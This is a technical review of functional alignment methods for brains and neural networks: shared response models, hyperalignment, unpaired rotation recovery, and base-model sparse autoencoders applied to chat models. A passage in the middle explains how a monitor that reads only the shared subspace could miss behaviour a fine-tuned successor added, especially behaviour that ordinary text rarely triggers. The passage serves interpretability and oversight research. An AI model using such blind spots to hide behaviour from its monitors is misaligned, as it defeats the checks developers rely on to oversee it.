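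The remainder for subject 1 is the third voxel's activity (1, 1, −1, −1), and for subject 2 it is the first voxel's (1, −1, −1, 1). Neither pattern has a counterpart in the other subject. The shared dimension accounts for 100 of the 104 units of squared activity in each subject, or 96%.

We can predict subject 2's response at the first moment from subject 1's by multiplying (3, 4, 1) by W₁ to get 5, then multiplying 5 by W₂' to get (0, 3, 4). The true response is (1, 3, 4). The prediction omits what is peculiar to either subject.

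A full rotation would also have to map subject 1's third voxel somewhere in subject 2's brain. The matrix X₁'X₂ has only one singular value above zero here, so the data determine where one direction goes and leave the other two undetermined. In real recordings, noise would determine where those two go. The example also shows a problem with hyperalignment's formula at k = 1, because the directions (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8, −0.6) give zero for both subjects at every moment, so they match perfectly but carry no information.

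### Allowing for noise

Chen and colleagues' main version is probabilistic. It treats the shared response at moment t, sₜ, as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. Subject i's voxels at that moment are then

xᵢₜ = Wᵢsₜ + μᵢ + noise, with noise variance ρᵢ² in every voxel.

The reason for treating S differently from Wᵢ is the amount of data behind each. A film has hundreds or thousands of moments for estimating one person's Wᵢ, but each sₜ rests on a single reading from each of a few dozen people at most. The fit alternates as before, using the expectation-maximisation algorithm, but the plain average in step 2 becomes

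sₜ = (C⁻¹ + Σᵢ I/ρᵢ²)⁻¹ Σᵢ Wᵢ'(xᵢₜ − μᵢ)/ρᵢ².

A subject whose noise has twice the standard deviation of another's gets a quarter of the weight, and the C⁻¹ term pulls the estimate towards zero when the evidence is weak. The algorithm also re-estimates C and each ρᵢ² in every round.

Chen and colleagues require the columns to be orthonormal for robustness and because this preserves the geometry of the responses over time. They see no reason to think that the brain's important response patterns are at right angles. In a follow-up, *A Convolutional Autoencoder for Multi-Subject fMRI Data Aggregation*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2016) report that accuracy drops without the constraint.

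### Accuracy, and how many dimensions to keep

The 2015 paper used four sets of recordings, each from a region suited to the material.

| Recording | Subjects | Time points | Region | Voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sherlock*, television episode | 16 | 1,976 | posterior medial cortex | 813 |
| *Raiders of the Lost Ark* | 10 | 2,203 | ventral temporal cortex | 500 per hemisphere |
| *Forrest Gump*, audio version | 18 | 3,599 | planum temporale | 1,300 per hemisphere |
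| Narrated story | 40 | 449 | default mode network | 2,500 per hemisphere |

Chen and colleagues first tested whether a shared response found in one group of people also appears in another. They split the *Sherlock* viewers into two random groups, fitted a model to each group using part of the episode, and compared the groups' average responses on the rest. Without any functional alignment, the average correlation was 0.26. Blurring the scans raised it, which suggests that the mismatch between people lies in fine detail. A shared response model with all 813 dimensions did as well as blurring by 6 mm, and the correlation with a 50-dimension model was 33% higher than with the 813-dimension one. Part of this gain comes from discarding noise, but we can't tell from correlation alone whether the model also discarded useful detail.

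Chen and colleagues also ran the harder film-segment test from the 2011 hyperalignment study. They built the shared response without the test person, fitted that person's W to it using half the film, and tested on the other half. On all three film recordings, the probabilistic model was more accurate than hyperalignment, anatomical alignment and two standard ways of reducing dimensions, principal components and independent components. The simpler version without probabilities came second. Reducing hyperalignment's dimensions afterwards with principal components had not improved its accuracy, so choosing the dimensions during the fit seems to matter.

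The *Raiders* maps also worked on responses to still pictures. With these maps, a classifier trained on other people's responses identified which picture a new person was looking at slightly more accurately than one trained on that person's own responses.

The best k depends on the use, and researchers usually choose it by accuracy on data left out of the fit. The exact value is often not critical. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues fitted the whole brain to *Sherlock*, accuracy in locating segments was 0.347 with 50 dimensions, 0.370 with 100, 0.374 with 200 and 0.369 with 500, where chance is about 0.001. Accuracy in matching spoken recollections to scenes from posterior medial cortex rose slightly over the same range, from 0.133 to 0.145.

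Fitting the whole brain at once can map a region in one person's brain to an area far larger than that region in another's, a problem these figures don't measure. Chen, Zhu and colleagues saw this when they marked posterior medial cortex in one person and used the fitted matrices to carry the mark into another person's brain. Fitting a separate small model in each searchlight largely prevented the spread.

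### Looking for differences in the remainder

The narrated story had two possible interpretations. Before hearing it, half of the 40 listeners received information favouring one interpretation, and the other half received information favouring the other. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a listener's group from their brain activity.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
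| Original responses | 0.72 |
| Response shared by everyone, 3 dimensions | 0.54 |
| Remainder after removing those 3 dimensions | 0.70 |
| Response shared within each group, nothing removed first | 0.72 |
| Response shared within each group, after removing 10 dimensions shared by everyone | 0.82 |

Classifying people into the two groups by the response everyone shares gives accuracy near the chance level of 0.5. Removing that response doesn't help by itself, because the difference between the groups is still mixed with noise and personal quirks. Accuracy rose only when Chen and colleagues fitted a second shared response model within each group, which picked out what its members had in common beyond the general response. They tried several sizes for both models, so the accuracy of 0.82 may be somewhat optimistic.

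The split also depends on the method. When Chen and colleagues estimated the shared response with principal or independent components, they could use it to tell the groups apart about 70% of the time, and removing it also removed the difference between them.

### How the alignment methods compare

No method is the most accurate in every comparison. Richard and Thirion cite *An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding* (Bazeille and colleagues, 2021), which they both worked on, as evidence that the shared response model is sometimes more accurate than Procrustes alignment. *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging* (2021) tested how accurately whole-brain methods locate film segments in four datasets. Three methods that extract statistically independent components were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than the rest.

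Functional alignment methods can differ less from one another than from anatomical alignment. *Functional Inter Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment* (2025) tested how well a classifier could tell function words from content words using a new person's brain activity. Anatomical alignment gave an accuracy of 0.508, barely above the chance level of 0.5. Hyperalignment reached 0.611, and two methods that find components common to all subjects, group independent component analysis and multiset canonical correlation analysis, reached 0.637 and 0.638. The paper tested hyperalignment with a different procedure, so its slightly lower accuracy may not mean much.

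In other settings, anatomical alignment is hard to improve on. In *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data*, Jeganathan, Paton and colleagues (2024) fitted maps on brain responses to an hour of film and used them to classify 18 kinds of task activity. Classification was 87.2% accurate with anatomical alignment and 85.6% with Procrustes alignment. They then fitted the Procrustes rotation to an equal mixture of the group's template and the person's own data, which pulls the rotation towards leaving the data unchanged. Accuracy rose to 93.6% in the 20 people used to choose the mixture, and the mixture also beat both alternatives in three new groups. However, a more advanced registration that used brain function and tissue type did about as well on its own.

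Barbarant and colleagues also found that some functional methods did worse than anatomical alignment. They trained classifiers on one person's brain activity to recognise 27 object categories and tested them on another's, for every pairing of three people. Average accuracy was 0.121 with anatomical alignment, 0.075 with ProMises, 0.108 with an older method that matches vertices by optimal transport, and 0.140 with their own faster optimal transport method. In a larger test with 13 people, both optimal transport methods beat anatomical alignment and didn't differ significantly.

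ProMises did much better in Jeganathan and colleagues' tests, about as well as their mixture, probably because they had more fitting data per vertex. They fitted small patches of cortex on an hour of film, whereas Barbarant and colleagues fitted the whole brain with a compressed version whose map can have no more dimensions than there are samples. A shared response model's map between two people is similarly limited to at most k dimensions.

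Jeganathan and colleagues also found a flaw in how many studies test alignment. Researchers often align people to a template built from those same people, so the template already contains each person's noise at the matching vertices. This biases the fit towards leaving the data in place, and accuracy rises for reasons unrelated to function. When the template came from the same ten people being aligned, 69% of a small test spot's magnitude stayed in place after alignment, compared with 12% when it came from ten others. *Boosting hyperalignment performance with age-specific templates* reports that hyperalignment also works better when the template comes from people of similar age.

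### A shared subspace for two checkpoints

The shared response model has already been useful on artificial networks. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) independently trained ten networks for each combination of two image classifier designs and two datasets. They fitted the model on the networks' responses to one set of images and tested it on others. In the last hidden layer of the simpler design, the shared response explained 91% of the variance on one dataset and 89% on the other. It explained less in earlier layers and in the larger design, ResNet18. Lu and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more freedom to arrive at different representations.

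Suppose a developer fits the method to a language model and its successor on the same text. Call the fitted matrices W_Y for the base model and W_X for the successor. A base-model probe w becomes W_XW_Y'w on the successor, in place of the Qw that a full rotation gives. Only the part of w inside the shared subspace survives. For any probe or feature direction, that part is

‖W_Y'w‖² / ‖w‖²,

which a developer can compute before relying on the transferred tool. A value near 1 means that the subspace contains almost the whole direction. It doesn't guarantee that the successor uses the direction in the same way, which takes a test on the successor itself. In the worked example, a probe that reads subject 1's third voxel scores 0, and no part of it reaches subject 2.

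Fitting takes little compute even with a lot of text. Richard and Thirion point out that the method depends only on second-order statistics, so one can compute these once and discard the recordings. For two checkpoints, these statistics are three square matrices as wide as the residual stream, regardless of the number of tokens.

The case for a small k is weaker for models than for brains. Brain researchers discard dimensions partly to remove scanner noise, but a checkpoint given the same text twice produces the same activations, apart from rounding. Most of what a small k discards is therefore something the model computes. A larger k keeps more of it, until the text no longer determines the extra directions and the fit begins to match them arbitrarily. Testing the fit on held-out text can show where this begins.

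The remainder is the natural place to look for what further training added, but not everything in it is new. Because the fit minimises squared error, it uses its k dimensions for the directions with the most variance, so a low-variance feature that both checkpoints share can end up in the remainder. If training has stretched a direction, part of it will also stay in the remainder, because orthonormal columns can't change its length. A developer with several successors trained in the same way could use the two-step procedure from the narrated story, first removing what the successors share with the base model and then looking for what their remainders have in common.

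This search is needed even when the shared response explains most of the variance. If subject 2 in the worked example were the successor, the one-dimensional fit would explain 96% of its activity but miss everything it does differently from subject 1, so a monitor that read only the shared response would show no difference between them. The fit could also miss a behaviour introduced by fine-tuning if ordinary text rarely triggers it, because the behaviour would add very little to the variance. Dictionaries trained jointly on two models are meant to separate individual features that are shared from those that are new.

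Jeganathan and colleagues' mixture could provide a different safeguard for a fine-tuned model. The successor inherits its parent's coordinates, so leaving its activations in place is a sensible default, as anatomical alignment is for brains. Mixing some of the successor's own activations into the target would pull the fitted rotation towards that default wherever the text provides little evidence for departing from it.

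## Can the rotation be found without paired data?

Film-based hyperalignment and the shared response model both need recordings of people watching the same film. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* notes that such recordings are often unavailable. Two laboratories may have shown different films, or one may have scanned people who were watching nothing. Some researchers instead match data points across recordings using something other than the stimulus. Others use no matches and look for a rotation that lines up the shapes of the two datasets.

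### Matching brains by their connections

Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby (2018), in *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome*, kept the Procrustes fit but changed the rows of the data matrix. In their method, connectivity hyperalignment, each row holds the strength of connection between every voxel in a patch and one target elsewhere in the cortex, instead of the patch's responses at one moment. The strength of a connection is the correlation between the two time series over a whole scan. Because this correlation summarises the scan in one number, the timing of events doesn't have to match between people. The method therefore works even on resting scans, which have no corresponding moments.

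The targets are 1,284 overlapping discs of cortex, each 13 mm in radius, spread evenly over the surface. Three time series represent each disc, which makes 3,852 rows. Disc 700 in one brain corresponds to disc 700 in another because anatomical alignment put them in the same place. The three time series within a disc may not correspond if they are calculated separately in each brain, so Guntupalli and colleagues first aligned the voxels within each disc across people, then took the three main patterns of activity from the group average.

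The subjects no longer need a shared stimulus, but the fit still depends on knowing which row goes with which. Shuffling the disc numbers in one brain would ruin it, just as shuffling the moments of a film would. Anatomy supplies the pairs and only has to be accurate to roughly the size of a disc, but the resulting alignment is much finer. After anatomical alignment alone, the correlation between one person's connections at a point on the cortex and the group's connections was only 0.005 higher at the same point than 3 mm away. After connectivity hyperalignment of film recordings, the difference was 0.21.

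Guntupalli and colleagues fitted the maps for 20 people on a 15-minute resting scan and tested them on a second scan. The average correlation between one person's connections and the group's rose from 0.35 to 0.66, slightly above the 0.64 between two scans of the same person. Some of this gain comes from filtering, because the maps give noisy locations less weight. A control with the filtering but without the improved matching reached 0.41. The fitted maps also helped with data recorded during tasks, raising the correlation between each person and the group from 0.58 to 0.65 on 46 activity maps.

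For 11 people who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, Guntupalli and colleagues could compare the method with film-based hyperalignment.

| Measure | Anatomical alignment | Connectivity hyperalignment | Film-based hyperalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying 15-second film segments | 1.04% | 10.37% | 13.65% |
| Correlation between people's pattern similarities | 0.210 | 0.308 | 0.322 |
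| Correlation between people's connections | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.575 |

Each method works best on the kind of data it was fitted to, and Haxby and colleagues rank the methods the same way in their 2020 review. Anatomy therefore provides most of the benefit of a shared film.

If two checkpoints use the same tokeniser, the tokens in their shared vocabulary can serve as similar targets. For each checkpoint, a developer could measure how every residual-stream coordinate varies with the score the model gives to each possible next token. This gives a matrix with one row per token, and the rows correspond across checkpoints even if the two are run on different texts. If the successor were an exact rotated copy and the texts were of the same kind, a Procrustes fit on these matrices would recover the rotation in the directions that vary with the token scores. This would still be a paired method, like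 connectivity hyperalignment, because the vocabulary supplies the pairs.

### Matching by distances alone

Gromov-Wasserstein alignment needs no correspondence of any kind. It measures the distances between points within each set and looks for the matching under which the two sets of distances agree best. Let Dᵢⱼ be the distance between points i and j in one set, Gₖₗ the distance between points k and l in the other, and Γᵢₖ the weight with which the method matches i to k. The aim is to minimise

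Σ (Dᵢⱼ − Gₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

summed over all i, j, k and l, with every point receiving its full share of weight. A Procrustes fit on the matched points then gives the rotation.

Suppose each set consists of the three corners of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. Because the sides all differ in length, only one of the six possible matchings between the corners preserves every distance. If the sides are 5, 5 and 6 instead, swapping the two corners at the ends of the longest side changes no distance. Two matchings then preserve every distance, and we can't tell from the distances which is right.

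With hundreds of points, the search can settle on a poor matching that no small change improves. For this reason, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, ran it 500 times from random starts for each comparison. They matched human judgments of how similar 1,854 objects look with image networks' internal distances. The method worked best for CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions, matching 20% of objects correctly. For networks trained on images alone, without labels, it matched single objects no better than chance, but it still put objects in the right broad category more often than chance. *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations* uses this approach to compare brains with each other, based on their responses to natural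 scenes.

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, tested several unpaired methods on eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. For each person, they trained a separate encoder that compresses a brain response into a shorter vector, so that repeated viewings of a photograph give similar vectors. They then looked for rotations between people's vectors using only photographs that one person alone had seen. They grouped each person's vectors into clusters, matched the clusters across people by their similarities to one another, and refined the result with repeated Procrustes fits.

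The test used 515 other photographs that everyone had seen. The task was to use one person's response to a photograph to find another person's response to the same photograph. By chance, the correct response would rank first 0.2% of the time and 258th on average.

| Data | Alignment | Right photograph first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed scans | None | 0.7% | 189 |
| Compressed scans | Gromov-Wasserstein | 1.1% | 166 |
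| Encoder vectors | Gromov-Wasserstein | 46.5% | 81 |
| Encoder vectors | Unpaired rotation | 78.0% | 2.7 |
| Encoder vectors | Unpaired rotations, reconciled across all eight people | 82% | 2.1 |
| Encoder vectors | Procrustes fit on paired photographs | 88.2% | 1.7 |

When Gromov-Wasserstein alignment of the encoder vectors didn't rank the correct photograph first, it ranked it about 150th on average. The comparison with the unpaired rotation isn't entirely fair, because Gromov-Wasserstein had only the 515 test photographs, while the rotation drew on thousands of others. The rotation also used encoder vectors rather than raw brain data. All eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge may account for some of the agreement.

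With no more than 485 shared photographs per pair of people, the paired fit beat a method that used thousands of unshared ones. The unpaired search was also unstable. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues generated ten candidate rotations for each pair of people and chose among them by consistency. Rotating from person A to B and then to C should give the same result as rotating directly from A to C. This check works without paired data but requires at least three people.

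### What means and covariances can determine

Why should unpaired data contain any information about a rotation? Suppose the successor is an exact rotated copy of the base model, and both sets of activations have mean zero. A successor activation is then x = yQ', and the covariance matrices of the two models satisfy

C_X = Q C_Y Q'.

A developer can estimate each matrix from a different collection of text, as long as the two collections are of the same kind. The base model's matrix factors as C_Y = ALA', where the columns of A are the model's principal axes (the perpendicular directions that a principal components analysis finds) and the diagonal matrix L holds the variance along each. The successor has the same variances, and its principal axes are the columns of QA. If no two variances are equal, the developer can easily match the axes by ranking them by variance in each model and pairing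 those with the same rank.

The trouble is that a principal axis has no preferred end. If a is an axis, so is −a, and software that computes the successor's axes may return either. Calling the computed axes B, the data are consistent with every matrix of the form

Q = BFA',

where F is diagonal and each of its entries is 1 or −1. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, that leaves 2⁷⁶⁸ candidates, or about 10²³¹.

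Equal variances make the rotation more ambiguous. If ten axes have the same variance, any rotation among them gives ten equally good axes, so the covariances can't determine how those ten correspond. Whitening is the extreme case. It rescales the data to have a variance of 1 in every direction, so every orthogonal matrix fits equally well.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that, for a class of networks with whitened outputs, no statistic built from means and covariances of unpaired samples identifies the rotation between two networks. They also prove that if the outputs have k dimensions and the two networks differ exactly by a rotation, k pairs that span all the dimensions are enough to determine it exactly. When the match is only approximate, more pairs help by averaging out the discrepancies.

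### Four candidates in two dimensions

Means and covariances leave out much of the information in a set of activations. Suppose the first coordinate of a base model's activations equals 4 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8. The second coordinate is independent of the first, and equals 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 with probability 0.8. Both have mean zero, and their variances are 4 and 1. The successor's activations have the same distribution rotated anticlockwise by 30 degrees, but they come from different text, so they can't be paired with the base model's.

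The successor's covariance matrix is [3.25, 1.30; 1.30, 1.75]. Its principal axes are (0.866, 0.5), with variance 4, and (−0.5, 0.866), with variance 1. The base model's axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Either of the successor's axes could point the other way, so there are four candidates for Q.

| Signs of the two axes | Q | Skewness of the mapped coordinates | Distance of Q from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
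| +, + | [0.866, −0.5; 0.5, 0.866] | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.73 |
| −, + | [−0.866, −0.5; −0.5, 0.866] | −1.5, 1.5 | 2.00 |
| +, − | [0.866, 0.5; 0.5, −0.866] | 1.5, −1.5 | 2.00 |
| −, − | [−0.866, 0.5; −0.5, −0.866] | −1.5, −1.5 | 2.73 |

All four candidates turn the successor's covariance matrix into exactly the base model's, with variances of 4 and 1. We can choose among them using skewness, the average cubed value divided by the cube of the standard deviation, because reversing an axis reverses the sign of its skewness. For the base model's first coordinate, the average cube is (64 − 4)/5 = 12 and the standard deviation is 2, so the skewness is 12/8 = 1.5. The second coordinate is a half-size version of the first, so its skewness is also 1.5. Only the first candidate, the true rotation, gives 1.5 for both coordinates.

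Skewness can be checked one axis at a time, so 768 dimensions take 768 comparisons rather than 2⁷⁶⁸. This check fails on any axis where the distribution is symmetrical, because the skewness is zero in both directions. A very small skewness is also hard to measure, because sampling error alone gives a skewness of about 0.02 in either direction with 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution.

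Whitening the example by halving the first coordinate gives both coordinates a variance of 1, so every rotation now preserves the covariance. Skewness narrows these infinitely many candidates to two. Both remain because the two coordinates now have identical distributions, so no amount of unpaired data would show whether they had been swapped.

### When the data allow only one answer

The general theorem, from *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026), is that unpaired data determine the map between two models if and only if the data have no symmetry other than leaving every point where it is. A symmetry is a rearrangement of the data, such as the exchange of coordinates in the whitened example, that preserves all distances between points and leaves the distribution unchanged.

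If the data have a symmetry, applying it before the true map gives a second map that matches every distance and the whole distribution equally well. Conversely, if two different maps both match, applying one and then undoing the other rearranges the data without changing the distances or the distribution, so the combination is a symmetry.

If points are spread evenly over a sphere, any rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. If some of the points are concentrated around one place, only rotations about the axis through that place do. A second, smaller concentration off this axis rules out those rotations too and leaves one mirror reflection, which a third concentration can remove. Syrota and colleagues prove that having no symmetries is the normal case, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change to a symmetrical distribution can remove all its symmetries, and no sufficiently small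 change to the result can bring one back.

A near-symmetry can be almost as harmful as an exact one, because a wrong alignment can fit the unpaired data almost as well as the right one. Syrota and colleagues aligned separately trained networks on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where flipping a picture left to right usually gives another plausible picture. Their method succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts. In the other seven, the top match was the mirror image for 87% to 99% of test faces and the right face for at most 11%.

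The theorem also assumes that both models assign the same distance to any two data points. With straight-line distances, this holds only if the models differ by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Syrota and colleagues avoid this restriction by using each model's decoder to measure distances in the original data, and fitting a flexible map. For networks trained on pictures of clothing under different statistical assumptions, their unpaired method found the right picture 87.1% of the time. The best rotation fitted on true pairs found it only 7.1% of the time, so no rotation would have been good enough. On the faces, a rotation fitted on pairs was right at least 99% of the time, so the difficulty there was finding the rotation without pairs.

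Syrota and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of unpaired data. If both models process the same items but their order is lost, the distances between items almost always determine it exactly, even when the underlying distribution is symmetrical. If the models process different items, the estimate approaches the right map as the samples grow, but the theory gives no rate of convergence. Both guarantees assume that the algorithm finds the best possible matching, which it may not.

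Some common training objectives make the rotation harder to identify. Syrota and colleagues point out that these objectives push a network's outputs towards an even spread over a sphere or a standard normal distribution, both of which look the same after any rotation. Balestriero and LeCun use such an objective but still recover rotations without pairs. This is presumably possible because their networks only approximate the target, and the outputs for a real collection of pictures and captions still form clumps of different sizes.

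### From word translation to pictures and captions

Unpaired alignment of this kind began with translation. Researchers trained word vectors separately for two languages and found that a rotation approximately related them, so finding the rotation without a dictionary would give translations. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Adversarial methods train a map against a second network, which is trained to distinguish mapped vectors from genuine ones. Other methods search directly for a matching, either with Gromov-Wasserstein alignment or with Wasserstein Procrustes, which alternates between matching words and refitting the rotation. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (Kordes and Dorent, 2026) notes that researchers developed all of these methods on word vectors from different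 languages.

An adversarial method called vec2vec later extended the idea to embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts. Its simpler successor, mini-vec2vec, replaces the adversarial training with clustering, matching and Procrustes fits, and is the method that Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used on brains. Schnaus and colleagues added their own version, GeoWarP, for embeddings from models as different as an image network and a language model. It works as follows:

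1. Take 10,000 vectors at random from each set and group each sample into 30 clusters.
2. Match the cluster centres so that the similarities among them agree as closely as possible.
3. Repeat this 30 times with new samples and average the results into a rough map.
4. Use the rough map to match individual vectors one to one, and fit a first rotation to these provisional pairs.
5. Apply the rotation, match a new sample of vectors one to one, and refit the rotation. Do this 100 times.

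The method starts from clusters because a random start gives the refinement almost nothing to build on, and because models of different kinds agree more on broad groupings than on fine detail. It matches vectors one to one because, in high dimensions, a few vectors tend to be the nearest neighbour of many others, and matching every vector to its nearest neighbour would use those few repeatedly.

The usual score for unpaired alignment is the fraction of candidates closer than the true match, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For pairs of text encoders, vec2vec scored 0.4094 on average, mini-vec2vec 0.0003 and GeoWarP 0.0000. Matching images with captions is much harder. Over 21 combinations of image and language models, GeoWarP averaged 0.154 and mini-vec2vec 0.223. At 0.154, about 6,200 of 40,000 captions rank closer than the correct one. The alignment is good enough to sort images into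 broad types, but not to identify individual captions.

Balestriero and LeCun ran GeoWarP unchanged with a different text encoder, which they had trained as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns to give two views of the same thing similar embeddings. In their preferred version, the two views are different descriptions of one picture. They prove that, under idealised conditions, separately trained JEPAs whose views are related in the same way learn the same embedding up to a rotation. To test this without pairs, they took images from one half of the COCO collection and captions from the other, fitted the map between their encoder and a standard image network, and scored it on 40,504 new image-caption pairs. They also used the map to classify images by comparing them with class names.

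| Text encoder | Fraction closer than the true match | CIFAR-10, ten classes | ImageNet-100, right class among top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, 109 million parameters | 0.018 | 86.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters | 0.018 | 83.4% | 47.6% |
| Next-token model trained on the JEPA's texts | 0.287 | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| CLIP's text encoder, trained on 400 million image-text pairs | 0.006 | 84.0% | 68.7% |
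| Range over encoders, with the map fitted on 82,783 pairs | 0.002–0.005 | 83–92% | 57–88% |

With the best encoders, the unpaired map classifies images nearly as well as maps fitted on tens of thousands of pairs, but it is less precise. Its score of 0.018 means that about 700 captions rank ahead of the right one, compared with 80 to 200 for the paired maps. The small next-token model did poorly because about half of its runs failed completely.

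The amount of unpaired data also matters. On the smaller Flickr collection, with about 15,000 images and the captions of 15,000 others, the JEPA map ranked the right caption first for 16.4% of test images, and no other kind of encoder exceeded 0.3%. The JEPA's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points.

Someone who has no paired data must also judge the result without it. Schnaus and colleagues found that centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between two models, explained 69% of the variation in how well GeoWarP worked across scientific fields. But this measure requires paired data, and they describe predicting success from unpaired data alone as an open problem. Choosing among several runs seems easier. In all six of Balestriero and LeCun's Flickr tests with the JEPA, the run that scored best of the five on the method's own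 objective was also the most accurate. But on CelebA, a wrong answer can fit the data almost perfectly.

### Two checkpoints without pairs

A fine-tuned successor starts from its parent's weights, which gives a developer information that none of these methods uses. In the two-dimensional example, the true rotation is the candidate nearest the identity, at a distance of 0.73. Choosing the nearest candidate also works in any number of dimensions if no principal axis has turned by more than 90 degrees. The developer chooses the sign that gives each matched pair of axes a positive dot product, which settles all 768 signs without measuring skewness.

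Checkpoints far apart in one training run may still be close enough for this rule to work. Between McCann's early and late Pythia checkpoints, the average cosine between each axis and its rotated image was about 0.72. This average depends only on the trace of the rotation, so it is the same for any set of perpendicular axes, including the principal axes. Some axes may still have turned more than 90 degrees, and the rule would get their signs wrong. The identity is not a useful guide for runs with different random starts.

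Axes can be hard to match even when their signs are known. Many of the smaller variances in a residual stream are likely to be close together, and a little sampling error mixes axes with nearly equal variances. Further training also changes the variances, so the axis ranked 300th in the parent may be 310th in the successor. A developer could skip the axes and start GeoWarP's alternating steps from the identity rather than the rough map from clusters. Where the data provide little evidence, the result would then tend to stay near the parent's coordinates.

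Unpaired methods also assume that the two collections of text are of the same kind. If the parent's activations come from public web pages and the successor's from patient records, their covariances will differ even if the models are identical, and the fitted rotation may reflect the difference in text. When Schnaus and colleagues took images and captions from different collections, the average score worsened moderately, from 0.154 to 0.236. A developer can measure the effect by running the parent on both kinds of text and aligning the two sets of activations. The correct rotation is then the identity, so any departure from it is error.

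None of these studies used a fully unpaired map to carry SAE features or a probe between language models. In the closest test, which was on brains, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues aligned people's vectors with a rotation fitted without paired data. They trained a linear decoder to predict a person's voxel responses from that person's aligned vectors, then gave it other people's vectors without refitting it. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.350 with the measured responses, about 81% of the 0.431 obtained with the same person's vectors.

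This is encouraging for probes, which read a single broad direction and may tolerate some error in the map. Dictionary features will probably tolerate less, because many of them point in similar directions and a map that is right only about broad groupings could confuse one with another. The near-perfect scores for pairs of text encoders suggest that matching might work much better between two language models than between an image network and a language model. But those scores are for one vector per text, and a dictionary reads a separate activation at every token.

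A few known pairs can also remove much of the guesswork. GeoWarP can use them in both its cluster matching and its Procrustes fits. With 20 image-caption pairs, it matched or beat five of seven other methods that were given 1,000. A hospital that can't share patient records could agree on a small set of public texts with the model's developer, run them through the successor and send back the activations. Those pairs would determine the signs and the broad correspondence, and the unpaired activations could refine the fit.

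## Base-model sparse autoencoders applied unchanged to chat models

A developer who has fine-tuned a model may not need to fit a map. The fine-tuned model inherits the original model's coordinates, so the simplest option is to run the original's sparse autoencoder unchanged, with the same labels, on the fine-tuned model's activations. A rotation is only worth fitting if it does better than this.

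*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety and language identity in chat models, applies dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B directly to the chat version. To justify this, it cites results from Kissane and colleagues (2024) and from Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who trained the Gemma 2 dictionaries.

### Splicing a dictionary into a model

Kissane and colleagues studied three base models, Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, and their chat versions. For each pair, they trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, then tested each dictionary on both models. They trained the dictionaries on residual stream activations from a middle layer (layer 16 for Mistral), using text from the Pile, a large general collection.

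Their main test was splicing. They ran the model up to the chosen layer, replaced the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, and let the model finish its prediction. If the reconstruction has lost something the model needs, the next-token loss rises. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered puts the rise on a scale:

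loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L_clean).

L_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 100% means the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and 0% means it is no better than zeros. With the base model's dictionary in Mistral's chat model, the three losses were 1.70, 1.80 and 10.37, so the score is 8.57/8.67, or 98.85%. The chat model's own dictionary scored 99.01%.

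| Dictionary | Mistral model | Active features per token | Loss added | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

On the chat model, the base dictionary recovers almost as much of the loss as the chat dictionary but explains clearly less of the variance. On Qwen's chat model, the base dictionary even recovered more of the loss than the chat dictionary did (97.64% against 95.75%), but it explained much less of the variance (59.2% against 76.1%).

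Loss recovered is a generous measure because zeros are a poor substitute for an activation. Mistral would get a loss of 10.37 by guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and nearly any reconstruction improves on that. Kissane and colleagues themselves call the baseline unrealistic. Its effect is clearest on the chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions, where the untouched model had a loss of only 0.16. The base dictionary raised this to 0.49 and the chat dictionary to 0.46. The base dictionary is still nearly as good as the chat dictionary here, but both roughly tripled the loss, even though they scored 97.42% and 97.67% on loss recovered.

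Later work found similar results on newer models. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a dictionary from the base version of Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the base model's loss on web text and 0.886 to the chat model's. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on responses the chat model had written. The base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model, but the gap in reconstruction quality was wider. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly re-weights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

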